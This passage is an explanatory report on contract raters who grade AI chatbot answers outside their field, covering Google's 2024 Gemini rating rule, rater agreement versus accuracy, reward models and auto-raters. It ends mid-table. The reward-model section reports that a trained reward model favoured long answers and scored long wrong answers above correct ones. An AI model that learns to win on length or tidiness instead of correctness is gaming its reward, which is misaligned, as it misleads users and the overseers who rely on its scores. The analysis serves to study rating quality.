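# Contract Raters Who Grade AI Answers Outside Their Field of Expertise

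## How contract raters grade AI answers and where the ratings go

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to grade the chatbots' answers. Many of these people are contract raters, hired and managed for the AI company by a vendor such as GlobalLogic, Appen, Scale AI or Mercor. In the Guardian report *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) described thousands of contract raters working on Google's products through GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate ChatGPT conversations.

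Contract raters grade AI answers to users' questions on all kinds of subjects. Some of these questions are specialist prompts, meaning that only someone trained in a particular field can reliably check the answer. A rater who grades such an answer without that training produces an out-of-field rating. The harm such a rating does depends on how the rater arrived at it and how the company uses it.

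### One task from start to finish

AI companies seldom publish their rating instructions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots with human preferences, ranks collecting those preferences among the most opaque parts of the process. The main exception is the chip maker NVIDIA, which released more than 40,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, along with the raters' guidelines, in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Scale AI managed the raters for all but the multilingual part of the dataset. Contractors for Google and OpenAI have described broadly similar work to reporters.

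Suppose a user writes that her father has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and a heart that pumps weakly, and asks which drug would slow his pulse. The rater sees the question and two answers. Answer 1 is a short paragraph that suggests a beta blocker and warns against a drug called diltiazem. Answer 2 has headings and a table, and recommends diltiazem. Answer 1 is better, but the rater cannot tell that from how the answers look. Diltiazem can further weaken the pumping of such a heart, and cardiologists generally avoid it for such patients.

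Raters first decide whether to rate a task at all. In NVIDIA's project, raters flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever their own training. Raters outside the coding group also skip tasks with non-trivial code. Cox found that OpenAI's contractors choose a task from a dashboard, read the prompt and summarize in writing what the user wants before grading.

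If the task stays, the rater reads both answers and checks their claims. NVIDIA encourages raters to search the web but forbids them to use AI language models. A search would probably turn up the warning about diltiazem if the rater knew to check that claim. One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that her time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, for answers of about 500 words each and sometimes more. Reading two such answers once takes four or five minutes, which leaves about ten to find and check the important claims.

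Next come the rating dimensions, the aspects of an answer that raters score separately. A GlobalLogic worker named two to Bansal: factuality (is it true?) and groundedness (does it cite accurate sources?). NVIDIA has five, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- correctness and completeness
- coherence and clarity
- simple or complex language
- brevity or wordiness
- overall helpfulness, with a written explanation of 50 to 250 words

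On the correctness scale, a 4 means that the answer leaves out a little but doesn't mislead, while a 3 allows for some misleading information. A layperson cannot tell whether the diltiazem answer deserves a 4 or a 3. The top mark on the language scale is for text that only readers with deep expertise in the field can understand, so a rater can give that mark to an answer she doesn't understand and still have to score its correctness.

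In the final step, a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better answer. NVIDIA's scale runs from −3 (Answer 1 is much better) to +3 (Answer 2 is much better), with no zero, and the rater adds a reason of 10 to 50 words. Under the guidelines, raters consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, which includes the use of lists and tables. They use length and complexity only to break ties. This order is sensible for raters who can judge correctness, but those who see no difference in correctness move down to clarity and can end up choosing an answer because it has a table.

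### Credential and field

A credential is a degree or licence that covers one field, so a physicist with a PhD is an out-of-field rater of the diltiazem answers. She may search better and read a medical paper more patiently than someone who left school at 18, but she has no more training in cardiology. A nurse from a cardiac ward has some cardiology training, with or without a doctorate.

Vendors often recruit by credential. GlobalLogic calls its better-paid raters super raters. According to WIRED, as quoted by Slashdot, they must have a master's degree or a PhD, and they typically include writers, teachers and people from creative fields. Bansal's sources also mentioned smaller pods of specialists and some people with physics doctorates. NVIDIA was stricter and required raters of science and mathematics tasks to have a degree in a relevant subject. But science and mathematics range from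 geology to pharmacology, so most of that material is still outside any one rater's field.

A rater who meets a specialist prompt can skip it, research it within the time limit, or give a partial rating. A skipped prompt goes to someone else or stays unrated. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who skips a niche cardiology question. Google stopped letting raters of its Gemini chatbot skip such prompts in December 2024. In a partial rating, the rater grades the aspects she understands and notes that she lacks the expertise to grade the rest. In *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, a Google spokesperson told Engadget that a rater without subject knowledge could still report other problems, such as formatting.

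She can also guess, but a guess is recorded as a number from −3 to +3, just as a judgement is, and nobody who uses the data later can tell the two apart unless she admits to guessing. A similar problem arises when she can assess only part of the material and the task ends in a single choice between two answers, because the choice doesn't show which part she couldn't assess. Any note she leaves about this helps only if someone reads it before using the label.

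### Agreement without accuracy

Label accuracy is the share of ratings that match the verdict a competent and careful judge would reach. Measuring it is expensive because it requires such a judge. Vendors and researchers usually report agreement instead, the share of cases in which raters give the same verdict, because measuring that requires only a second rater.

The diltiazem question shows that raters can agree completely and still be wrong. Three raters without medical training each wrongly prefer the fuller, tidier Answer 2 and score the pair +2. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each pair, kept the three that agreed most and discarded the rest as outliers. If a cardiologist also rated this pair and scored it −3, their procedure would discard the cardiologist's score, average the other three and record that Answer 2 is better.

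This exact case would not have arisen in NVIDIA's project, because its raters skipped medical advice. The filter is reasonable when the outlying rater is careless or tired, which may be most of the time, but it fails when only the minority knows the subject. After filtering, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.894 for science and mathematics tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They credit this partly to the filtering. The figure is good evidence that the remaining raters agreed with each other, but much weaker evidence that their ratings were correct.

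Having raters discuss their scores has the same weakness, because agreement rises afterward whichever rater was right. At GlobalLogic, a second rater grades the same task, and the two meet if their scores differ. One worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the score. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Bansal also interviewed, said such collaboration can improve accuracy but expected the rater with more cultural capital or more motivation to sway the outcome.

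Rating errors can be random or systematic. A rater who guesses at random errs about equally in both directions, so a company can shrink the effect by averaging more raters. A rater who picks the longer answer whenever she is lost makes a systematic error if her colleagues do the same, and averaging a hundred of them only makes the wrong result look more certain. Much of the dispute over out-of-field rating is about which kind of error it produces.

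### Training a reward model

Developers train a reward model on human ratings so that it can score answers by itself. According to Lambert, the AI company and the vendor agree on instructions, and the ratings then arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a smaller contract worth about $500,000. The company expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones for poor quality. Developers then often reduce the graded scale to a record of which answer won, so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better".

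The usual method for turning these wins into scores dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then, as Lambert's *Lecture 8* sets out, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the raters' actual choices become likely. The label from the three agreeing raters raises the diltiazem answer's score and lowers the beta blocker answer's. The label doesn't include the reason Answer 2 won, so the model may come to favour diltiazem, tables, or length. *Lecture 8* points out that honesty, tone, format and length all end up in one number.

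The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, so a fairly small set of labels can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues built a reward model from their English and coding comparisons, about 32,000 in all, and used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user questions, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. But the reward model also favored long answers. Given a short correct answer and a short incorrect one, it scored the correct one higher in 84.6% of cases. When the incorrect answer was long, the figure fell to 59.8%. A second reward model, built from the same Llama model but trained on the multilingual comparisons, lost only 6.4 points on that test, so the difference probably came from the data. The raters were not necessarily wrong, since the longer answers in their tasks may often have been better. But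 a reward model can learn a pattern in the labels so strongly that it scores a wrong answer above a correct one. One wrong label in 32,000 has little effect, but a tendency shared by many raters can affect how the model scores answers that no human ever rated.

Not all of this work relies on human labels any more. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model, describes a focus on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, and on rewards generated by another model. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics problems with a definite final answer, but not advice about a father's heart. Wang and colleagues argue that human feedback remains important where answers are hard to verify.

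### Training an auto-rater

An auto-rater is an AI system that grades answers in place of human raters. According to WIRED's account of internal documents, GlobalLogic appears to be using its raters' work to train one for Google. Slashdot and Business Standard repeat this account but add no independent evidence.

Research on such systems is more open. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges to write a critique of two answers and then choose between them. They were concerned that, with only two options, a judge can choose correctly after an unreliable critique and still be rewarded by ordinary training. They therefore used human critiques to learn what a sound critique should cover. But human critiques are expensive, and 48,000 of the 60,000 training examples had only a label for the better answer, which may not have come from a person.

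Li and colleagues treat the label as the gold standard, whatever its origin. Their reward rule gives a judge 0 when its choice contradicts the label, and 1 plus a bonus for a good critique when the choice matches. Under the raters' mistaken diltiazem label, a judge that identifies the danger gets 0, while one that praises the table gets at least 1. The finished auto-rater can then repeat the mistake on every similar answer it grades, long after the rater who made it has left, with no second rater to disagree.

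### Measuring a product

A company can also average thousands of ratings to see whether this month's chatbot does better than last month's. One wrong label barely changes the average. Random errors make the comparison less precise, but collecting more ratings makes up for that. A systematic error is worse because it can favor one version. If raters prefer longer answers and the new version writes longer ones, its score goes up even if no more of its answers are right.

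Google told Engadget in December 2024 that contract ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and serve, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. It gave Bansal nearly the same statement nine months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions human evaluations that monitor a model during and after training, but it also lists "human-preference data" among the training material and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the methods. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) also lists human-preference data. Google does not specify in either document whose preferences it used, which could be those of Gemini's users, its own staff or vendors' raters. A rating that went into a reward model would affect the chatbot only indirectly.

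## The 2024 rule that stopped Gemini raters from skipping specialist prompts

Around the second week of December 2024, Google changed the rating instructions for Gemini, and GlobalLogic announced the change to its contract raters. TechCrunch saw the new guideline and some of the raters' internal messages about it, and reported on both the following week. Nearly everything outsiders know about the rule comes from that report. Engadget and Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) printed replies in which Google did not dispute the guideline's wording.

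### The old wording and the new

Under the old guideline, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" had to skip the task. The wording Engadget quotes, "please skip this task", is an instruction, though press accounts describe skipping as a choice. Raters did have some choice in practice, because they decided for themselves whether a prompt called for expertise and whether they had enough of it. For example, working out a percentage is mathematics, but most adults can check the result.

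The new guideline reverses the instruction: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters should instead "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they don't know the field. They can still skip a task if much of the prompt or answer is missing, or if the content is harmful and grading it requires special consent forms. Neither exception depends on the rater's knowledge, so a rater with no medical training would have to grade the two diltiazem answers from the previous section, which are complete and look harmless.

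"The parts of the prompt" is loose wording. Raters grade the answer, so Google presumably meant parts of the answer, which could be either rating dimensions or passages. If they are rating dimensions, the rater scores format and clarity but not factuality. If they are passages, she bases a factuality score on the sentences she can follow, so she obeys the instruction but still rates facts outside her field. Google's spokesperson gave formatting as an example, which fits the first reading, but that was said to a journalist, and it isn't clear that raters ever received the same explanation.

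### Where a skipped prompt goes

One contractor objected in an internal message that "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Techzine adds that raters with no background in rare diseases sometimes had to review highly technical answers about them.

The contractor assumed that GlobalLogic passed skipped prompts to better-qualified people, but nobody has reported whether it did. GlobalLogic had small pods of specialists, but the skipped prompts may have gone instead to the next free rater, who knew no more than the first. In June 2024, The Christian Science Monitor described recruiters at firms competing for GlobalLogic contracts flooding the LinkedIn inboxes of people whose profiles mentioned writing, editing or a humanities PhD. Few people in a workforce recruited this way would be qualified to judge an answer about a heart drug, though many could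 judge an essay well.

When raters couldn't check the facts in an answer, skipping also kept their factuality scores out of the data, no matter where the prompt went next. The contractor didn't mention this benefit.

Google continued to let its search raters skip tasks outside their expertise. About 16,000 contract raters grade Google Search results, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Their manual, *General Guidelines* (Google, 2024), describes a button for releasing a task and lists "lack expertise" among the reasons a rater can choose. In it, Google acknowledges that most raters have difficulty with some tasks, and mentions computer science and physics. Its examples of searches that might justify a release include ones about cortisol secretion and pandas, a Python library. The option was still in the edition Google (2025) published in January, a month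 after it withdrew the equivalent from Gemini raters.

If anything, Search raters need the option less. They grade web pages, so a rater who knows nothing about cortisol can still look up who published the page and whether the publisher has a good reputation, and the manual has detailed instructions for doing so. A Gemini answer has no author to look up, though it may cite sources. Rijo notes that Search raters also have to give pages on health, financial security and similar topics "the most scrutiny". The published wording of the Gemini rule makes no exception for such topics. Google may have a good reason to treat the two groups differently, for example if Gemini tasks are more often about style, but it hasn't given one.

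### Whether the ratings affect Gemini

Google had not answered TechCrunch when Techzine wrote its account. Google spokesperson Shira McNamara later issued a statement, which Android Authority printed, and Engadget received a nearly identical one. McNamara first said that raters do many kinds of tasks across many Google products, so the claims that follow are about rating in general, not specifically about factuality ratings of Gemini's answers.

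Google says the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. This would answer the contractor if the ratings were not used to train any part of Gemini and if the raters' errors cancelled out.

The first condition depends a lot on the word "directly". Google makes the same claim about Search on a help page, where it says that it uses raters' responses to evaluate changes but that "they don't directly impact how our search results are ranked". In the Search manual, Google says that no single rating can move a page up or down, but that ratings also help to improve search engines by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results. According to PPC Land, Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in an antitrust trial about a ranking system called RankEmbed that uses 70 days of search logs plus scores from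 human raters. So a ranking system at Google can learn from raters' scores while Google maintains that ratings have no direct effect on ranking.

This doesn't prove that Google trains Gemini on GlobalLogic's ratings. But McNamara's statement would still be true if those ratings were part of the human-preference data used to train Gemini 3 Pro. Google could have ruled that out by saying that it trains no model on the ratings.

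The second condition is about the combined ratings. Here too Search is the best-documented case, because Nayak explained the calculation in court. According to Rijo, raters score pairs of a query and a result. Google combines these scores into one for each query, and then into a single figure between 0 and 100 for a whole sample of queries, called information satisfaction. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower this figure by about half a point. If so, most everyday changes to Search probably move it by much less, and a bias of a tenth of a point could make a bad change look good.

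In 2023 Google ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments, in which raters compare search results with and without a proposed change. These and other kinds of tests led to 4,781 launches. The ratings help engineers decide which algorithm to keep, even though they may never be used as input to an algorithm.

A bias that raters share can skew a chatbot's results, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Google compares an old and a new version of Gemini on 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are specialist. On the other 900, raters judge correctly and prefer the old version 460 times and the new one 440 times. The old version is better on 60 of the 100 specialist prompts, but the new version writes longer and tidier answers, and raters who can't check the facts choose it 70 times.

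| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 520 | 480 |
| Count if raters toss a coin on specialist prompts (on average) | 510 | 490 |
| Count if raters prefer the tidier answer | 490 | 510 |

If out-of-field raters guess at random, the old version's lead shrinks, but on average it stays ahead. The worse version comes out ahead if those raters share a preference for tidy answers. The combined ratings are therefore reliable only if the raters' errors are roughly random, and Google has published no evidence that they are.

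The rule could also distort comparisons over time. Prompts that raters used to skip now count toward the average, scored by the people who would have skipped them. A chart of Gemini's ratings could therefore show a jump or a dip in December 2024 even if the chatbot hadn't changed. Comparing two versions in the same week avoids this problem.

### Style and format

Google also correctly noted that raters give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. But the contractor was worried about accuracy, and good feedback on formatting does not correct a wrong factuality score. Google's point addresses that concern only if raters can score the format and leave factuality blank.

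Google hasn't published the form that Gemini raters fill in, but its instructions for Search raters show how such a form can work. Search raters must answer every required question before they submit a task. Some tasks arrive with part of the form grayed out and labeled "No Rating Required", but raters don't choose which part. If the Gemini form is similar and factuality is a required question, a rater who has no idea whether the answer is true must enter a score anyway. Letting raters leave factuality blank wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an overall score or a choice between two answers also depends on the facts.

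Judging style can require knowledge of the field. A rater who wants the beta blocker answer to be shorter may think the warning about diltiazem is a digression, when it is the most important sentence for this patient. She may also mark an answer down for jargon when the technical term is the only accurate one. But the untrained rater has an advantage over a cardiologist in judging clarity. She is a layperson, like the woman who asked about her father, and a cardiologist may no longer notice which words a layperson won't know.

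Google also referred Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) that it released that same week. The benchmark checks whether answers are "factually accurate with respect to given inputs", meaning that they agree with the material supplied with the question. This is useful for testing a summary of a report, but the woman in the example supplied no document. If she had pasted in a bad leaflet that recommended diltiazem, an answer that faithfully repeated it would count as accurate but be dangerous for her father. The benchmark therefore can't replace a factuality rating by someone who knows the subject.

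### Rating only what one understands

Finally, the spokesperson argued that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters rate only the parts they understand. This argument comes closest to answering the objection, and it holds if raters can tell what they don't understand and Google uses their notes.

Understanding a sentence is much easier than knowing whether it is good advice. Suppose Answer 2 says that diltiazem slows the pulse but leaves out the danger to this patient. Any rater can understand the claim and confirm it with a quick search. A conscientious rater could check every sentence, find nothing false and give a high factuality score. She wouldn't add a note about missing expertise, because she would think she had understood everything. Partial rating is likely to miss such omissions, since noticing them usually takes some knowledge of the field.

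Raters who sense that a task is beyond their expertise may not have time to identify the problem. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey wasn't specific to Gemini, and some respondents may have meant training in the task itself rather than in medicine or law.

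If a rater notes that she knows nothing about cardiology, Google could discard her factuality score and keep her scores for clarity and format. This would give Google some usable feedback from her, whereas skipping gave it none, but someone else would still need to check the facts. Google could instead keep the factuality score and give it less weight, which would reduce the harm from a shared bias but not remove it. If nobody reads the notes, the data will include the scores that the old rule was meant to keep out.

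Google could filter ratings by these notes more easily if raters ticked a box than if they wrote a comment, which a person would have to read or a program would have to search for. Google could also use the notes to find the subjects its raters know least about and decide which specialists to hire. It is unknown whether Google uses the notes for either purpose.

### The case for the rule

None of the published accounts gives Google's reason for the change. Android Authority thought it at least felt like lowering standards to process more data, although it found that Google's explanation largely matched its own reading. There is a stronger case for the rule than the one Google made, but there is no evidence that the arguments below motivated Google.

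If raters skip hard prompts and nobody else takes them, Google measures Gemini mainly on easy ones. The average score is then too high, and a weakness in a field such as medicine could go unnoticed for months. Making raters grade the hard prompts at least puts those prompts back into the sample. Raters without training in the field can also catch some errors, such as a contradiction within an answer or a cited source that doesn't support the claim. But the argument for the rule depends on raters catching a fair number of the errors. If they approve every fluent answer, the average will be even more inflated than when they skipped, and the weakness will be harder to find.

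Raters may also have skipped prompts for convenience. Someone with 15 minutes to grade a long answer about tax law has an incentive to decide that it calls for critical expertise, even if she could have checked it with a careful search. Others may have skipped out of modesty. In both cases Google would lose ratings that these raters could have given.

Google already used a milder remedy in Search, where it warns raters that they may have to explain their reasons in more detail, depending on how many tasks they release and of what type. This would presumably draw attention to a rater who releases every long task, but not to one who releases an occasional question about cortisol. If Gemini raters were skipping prompts for convenience, a similar check could have dealt with that without forcing honest raters to grade answers they couldn't judge. Google or GlobalLogic may have tried this first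 and found that it didn't work.

The rule is a reasonable way to collect opinions on clarity and format from people who resemble Gemini's users. It is hard to defend as a way to collect factuality ratings, unless raters can leave factuality blank and someone qualified fills it in.

### What Google has not published

Neither Google nor GlobalLogic appears to have published how often raters skipped prompts before December 2024, or how often they have added notes since. Without those figures, it is impossible to say how much the rule matters. The change made little difference to the overall ratings if raters used to skip one prompt in a hundred, but a large difference if they skipped one in five, especially in the fields they knew least about.

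No public audit has measured the accuracy of these ratings either. An audit would be fairly cheap, because raters' notes already mark many of the ratings that need checking. Specialists could regrade a few hundred of those, plus some specialist prompts without notes, without seeing the original scores. This would show Google how often its out-of-field raters were wrong and whether their errors favored longer or tidier answers. Google may have already done this privately.

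Neither company seems to have announced that it revised the rule, so it may still be in force in October 2026, but the workforce has changed. More than 200 super raters, all contractors on Google's AI projects, including Gemini, lost their work in August 2025, according to a WIRED report relayed in Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*.

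## Google's raters with advanced degrees, and how often they meet questions they cannot check

The importance of the 2024 rule depends on how often raters meet questions they can't check. Google's contract raters complained about such questions well before the rule, when the chatbot was still called Bard.

### The Bard raters of 2023

*Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with people who rated Google's AI answers through the vendors Appen and Accenture. They received minimal training and earned as little as $14 an hour. They assessed answers on subjects in which they had no expertise, from medication doses to state laws, and some tasks had a three-minute deadline.

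Google's written instructions required little checking. Raters had to make sure that an answer contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but only using "your current knowledge or quick web search". Google told them that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary for judging helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dates his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google tells raters to treat the error as minor in that context.

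A rater doesn't need a degree in film to judge whether an error about a film is minor, but she needs far more knowledge to judge an error about medicine. Another example in the same instructions concerns doses of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Adults usually start on 10 milligrams a day, or 5 if they already take a diuretic. A rater with three minutes would find the 10-milligram dose on the first health site she opened. But if the user had mentioned taking a diuretic, she would have to know that this affects the dose to see that 10 milligrams was wrong.

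Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* says that in the lisinopril example, contractors judge whether Bard's dosage recommendations are true. Alba describes the example more narrowly, as concerning evidence that a rater could use to work out the right dose. Popular Science also describes a task in which raters receive a question, an answer, and a few sentences with their sources, along with a warning that answers may misrepresent the evidence or add to it. If the lisinopril example belongs to a task like that, the rater had to compare an answer with a supplied source, which a careful layperson can do. Either way, the example comes from a manual and doesn't show how often raters met questions about doses.

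Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. That is plausible, but the raters told Alba that they didn't know where their feedback went, so they could not easily have known whether this was true. Google also said in 2023 that it collects ratings on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models", and in the next sentence that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". Since Google uses the ratings to improve its models, there is good reason to read "directly" narrowly, including in the later statements about Gemini.

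Much of the evidence comes from a handful of raters, most of whom spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, spoke openly, and warned Congress in a May 2023 letter that the pace of work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The next month Appen dismissed six raters, who alleged that it was punishing them for organizing and for his letter. They got their jobs back before the end of June.

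### Who became a super rater

GlobalLogic began hiring its better-paid super raters in spring 2023. According to Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, one of the first 25 was Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade and started on May 1. By summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it then brought in staffing agencies to find more. Bansal reported in the Guardian that there were almost 2,000 super raters by September 2025. Fraizer reported 1,800 GlobalLogic raters in January of that year and about 1,400 in May, after a round of layoffs, so Bansal's figure may describe a peak or include more of the people hired through agencies.

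WIRED reported that super raters had to hold a master's degree or a PhD, while Fraizer says only that they usually do. Recruiters don't seem to have spent long on what applicants had studied. A recruiter from one of the staffing firms called a journalist who was reporting The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, promised the journalist a job with Google, and pushed for a start date within the week.

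Raters with advanced degrees were paid more. Fraizer gives a starting wage of $16 an hour for generalist raters and $20 or more for super raters. Goreja (2025), in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*, cites WIRED's report that super raters on GlobalLogic's own payroll earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same job. The gap fits Fraizer's statement that subcontracted workers earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages.

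Little evidence suggests that the degree changed the work. According to Fraizer, super raters do "the same kind of work" as generalists. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in specific areas of biology, but that on all but one task, the biologists did the same work as people with no advanced degree. AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't name this worker's vendor, so it may not have been GlobalLogic. If the account is typical, recruiters sought out people who could check answers about biology and then gave those answers to whoever was free, so the company's labels reflect very little of the expertise it paid for.

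### What reaches them, and how long they get

Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former teaching assistant in English at Vanderbilt University, was a GlobalLogic rater in 2024. The Christian Science Monitor describes two of his tasks. In one, Gemini was asked to name the best cricketer, and it chose Rohit Sharma for his batting average, then Virat Kohli for his match wins. Anyone with a search engine can check those statistics, and the choice between the two players is a matter of taste. The other task was a microbiology question about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mold.

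Cooper rated answers on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things, and his training suits him well to judge the first two. He received the mold question about six months before Google withdrew its instruction to skip prompts that required "critical expertise" the rater lacked. If that instruction already applied to his work, it didn't stop every specialist prompt from reaching untrained raters, perhaps because a question about petri dishes doesn't seem to require such expertise.

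In a later case from Bansal's interviews, a worker had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she was no expert, and the task haunted her. This is riskier than rating an answer outside her field, because the model may be given her mistakes as examples to imitate, while a wrong score would train it to prefer one bad answer to another. A super rater on the West Coast told Bansal that he had recently been instructed to check the accuracy of answers to two queries, one in astrophysics and one in mathematics, though he knew nothing about either subject.

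The timer makes such tasks harder, and some raters have even less than the 15 minutes that one of Bansal's sources described. A contractor who works on Google projects for GlobalLogic through the staffing firm Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she fact-checks all day and has five minutes for each task. Another Digitive worker said the man in charge of rating projects for Google told raters at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". He may have meant that their speed would help decide whether the vendor won the contract.

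A freelance writer outside this group describes the same pressure in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*. The writer has rated AI answers for several third-party companies and recalls time limits too short for a considered result.

Under a fixed time limit, raters are least able to finish checking answers on the subjects they know least about, because those answers need the most research. A cardiologist could judge the two diltiazem answers from the first section in a couple of minutes, but a layperson would have to learn what a weakly pumping heart is and that it changes which drugs are safe before checking the claims.

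In early February 2025, GlobalLogic made it harder for her to ask a colleague, though someone among the nearly 2,000 people with advanced degrees probably knew about petri dishes. The company banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to circulate a survey. According to Fraizer, it later told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, while still expecting them to be 97% accurate. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported the same target to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, and said the written guidance didn't cover the range of AI responses that raters see each day.

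How hard the 97% target is to meet depends on what GlobalLogic compares the ratings with, which is not clear from the published accounts. If the standard is a specialist's verdict, raters would need to know some astrophysics to reach the target on astrophysics questions, but if it is another rater's score, they would only need to predict that score.

### When two raters disagree

At GlobalLogic, as Bansal reported, two raters who have given the same task different scores meet to settle on one. A simple model shows what this does to out-of-field ratings. Suppose that two untrained raters each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They are then

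- both right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time
- both wrong 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time
- in disagreement the remaining 48%

The two raters agree on 52% of tasks before meeting and on all of them afterward. If the more forceful rater wins each argument, and forcefulness is unrelated to being right, half of the 48% they disagreed on end up correct. Label accuracy is then 36 + 24 = 60%, the same as for a single rater working alone, even though agreement has nearly doubled.

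The meeting can also hide which labels are less reliable. In this model, labels the raters agreed on from the start are right 69% of the time (36 of 52), while labels they argued over are right only half the time. A company that kept both original scores could give the disputed labels less weight or send them to a specialist, but a company that stores only the settled score can't tell which labels were disputed.

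Discussion helps if the rater with the better reasons tends to win. If the correct rater prevails in three out of four arguments, accuracy rises to 36 + 36 = 72%. That could well happen when one of the two has found a relevant source or has studied the subject. It seems less likely when both are guessing about bladder cancer. If both raters lean toward the longer answer, their errors are not independent, so they agree on the wrong answer more often, and they don't meet to discuss answers they agree on.

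Someone above the raters may also make the final decision. Allison Harbin, who has a PhD in English and worked on Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor that the people with the final say on the chatbot's ethics were not ethicists. She said they also settled disagreements over how to word sensitive answers. Giving the decision to a superior improves accuracy only if the superior knows the subject better than the raters do.

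### The layoffs and the auto-rater

GlobalLogic told Andrew Lauzon, one of the more than 200 contractors who lost their work in August 2025, that the project was in "ramp-down". Others told WIRED they suspected retaliation for complaining about pay and conditions, and some feared they had been training their own replacement. The internal documents that WIRED described give this fear some support, but they are better evidence of a plan to replace raters than of the reason for the layoffs. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* notes that it isn't clear whether the auto-rater was ready to take over.

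An auto-rater could also increase the share of questions that the remaining raters can't check. Google might give it the routine tasks first, because those are the easiest to verify, leaving raters with a higher proportion of specialist prompts even if users' questions stayed the same. Google could avoid this by hiring raters for particular fields. A few days before the news of the GlobalLogic layoffs, Elon Musk's company xAI cut more than 500 people, about a third of its annotation team, and presented the cut as a shift toward specialist trainers. Tom's Hardware noted that Google had announced no such shift.

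### From several a day to a percentage

The most direct public estimate of frequency comes from the West Coast super rater, who told Bansal that he gets several questions a day that he isn't qualified to handle. If "several" means three to five, and he completes 32 tasks of 15 minutes each in an eight-hour day, between 9% and 16% of his tasks are outside his field.

This calculation combines the number of questions he gave with the 15-minute limit a different rater described. The result depends heavily on how long a task takes. The last row of the table uses a pace reported by The Christian Science Monitor. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, got through 12,000 queries in four days with a team of four, or about 750 per person per day if the four include her.

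| Time per task | Tasks in eight hours | Three out-of-field tasks a day | Five out-of-field tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16 | 19% | 31% |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 9% | 16% |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 3% | 5% |
| 38 seconds | 750 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Nobody can read and check a 500-word answer in 38 seconds, so Mihai's team must have been doing a quicker kind of sorting. Many raters also work less than eight hours a day. Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had a median of 29 paid hours a week, enough for about 23 fifteen-minute tasks a day. Three to five of those tasks would be 13% to 22% of the day's total.

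Even with the right task length, one man's account could not establish a rate for the whole workforce. He may remember the astrophysics question because it was so far beyond him, and forget many easy ones. A journalist investigating poor working conditions is more likely to hear from people with bad experiences. The rater's queue and education may also be unusual. A colleague with a physics degree, given the same tasks, would have reported a different number of questions they could not check.

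Other errors make his count too low, because he can count only the questions that he recognizes as beyond him. He would miss a question if the answer seemed simple but left out a danger, like the one about diltiazem.

### What a survey of raters adds

The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reaches many more people. Behind its headline figure of 87% who regularly receive tasks they aren't trained for, the detailed answers show a milder picture:

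| How often | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Several times a day | 20% |
| Several times a week | 26% |
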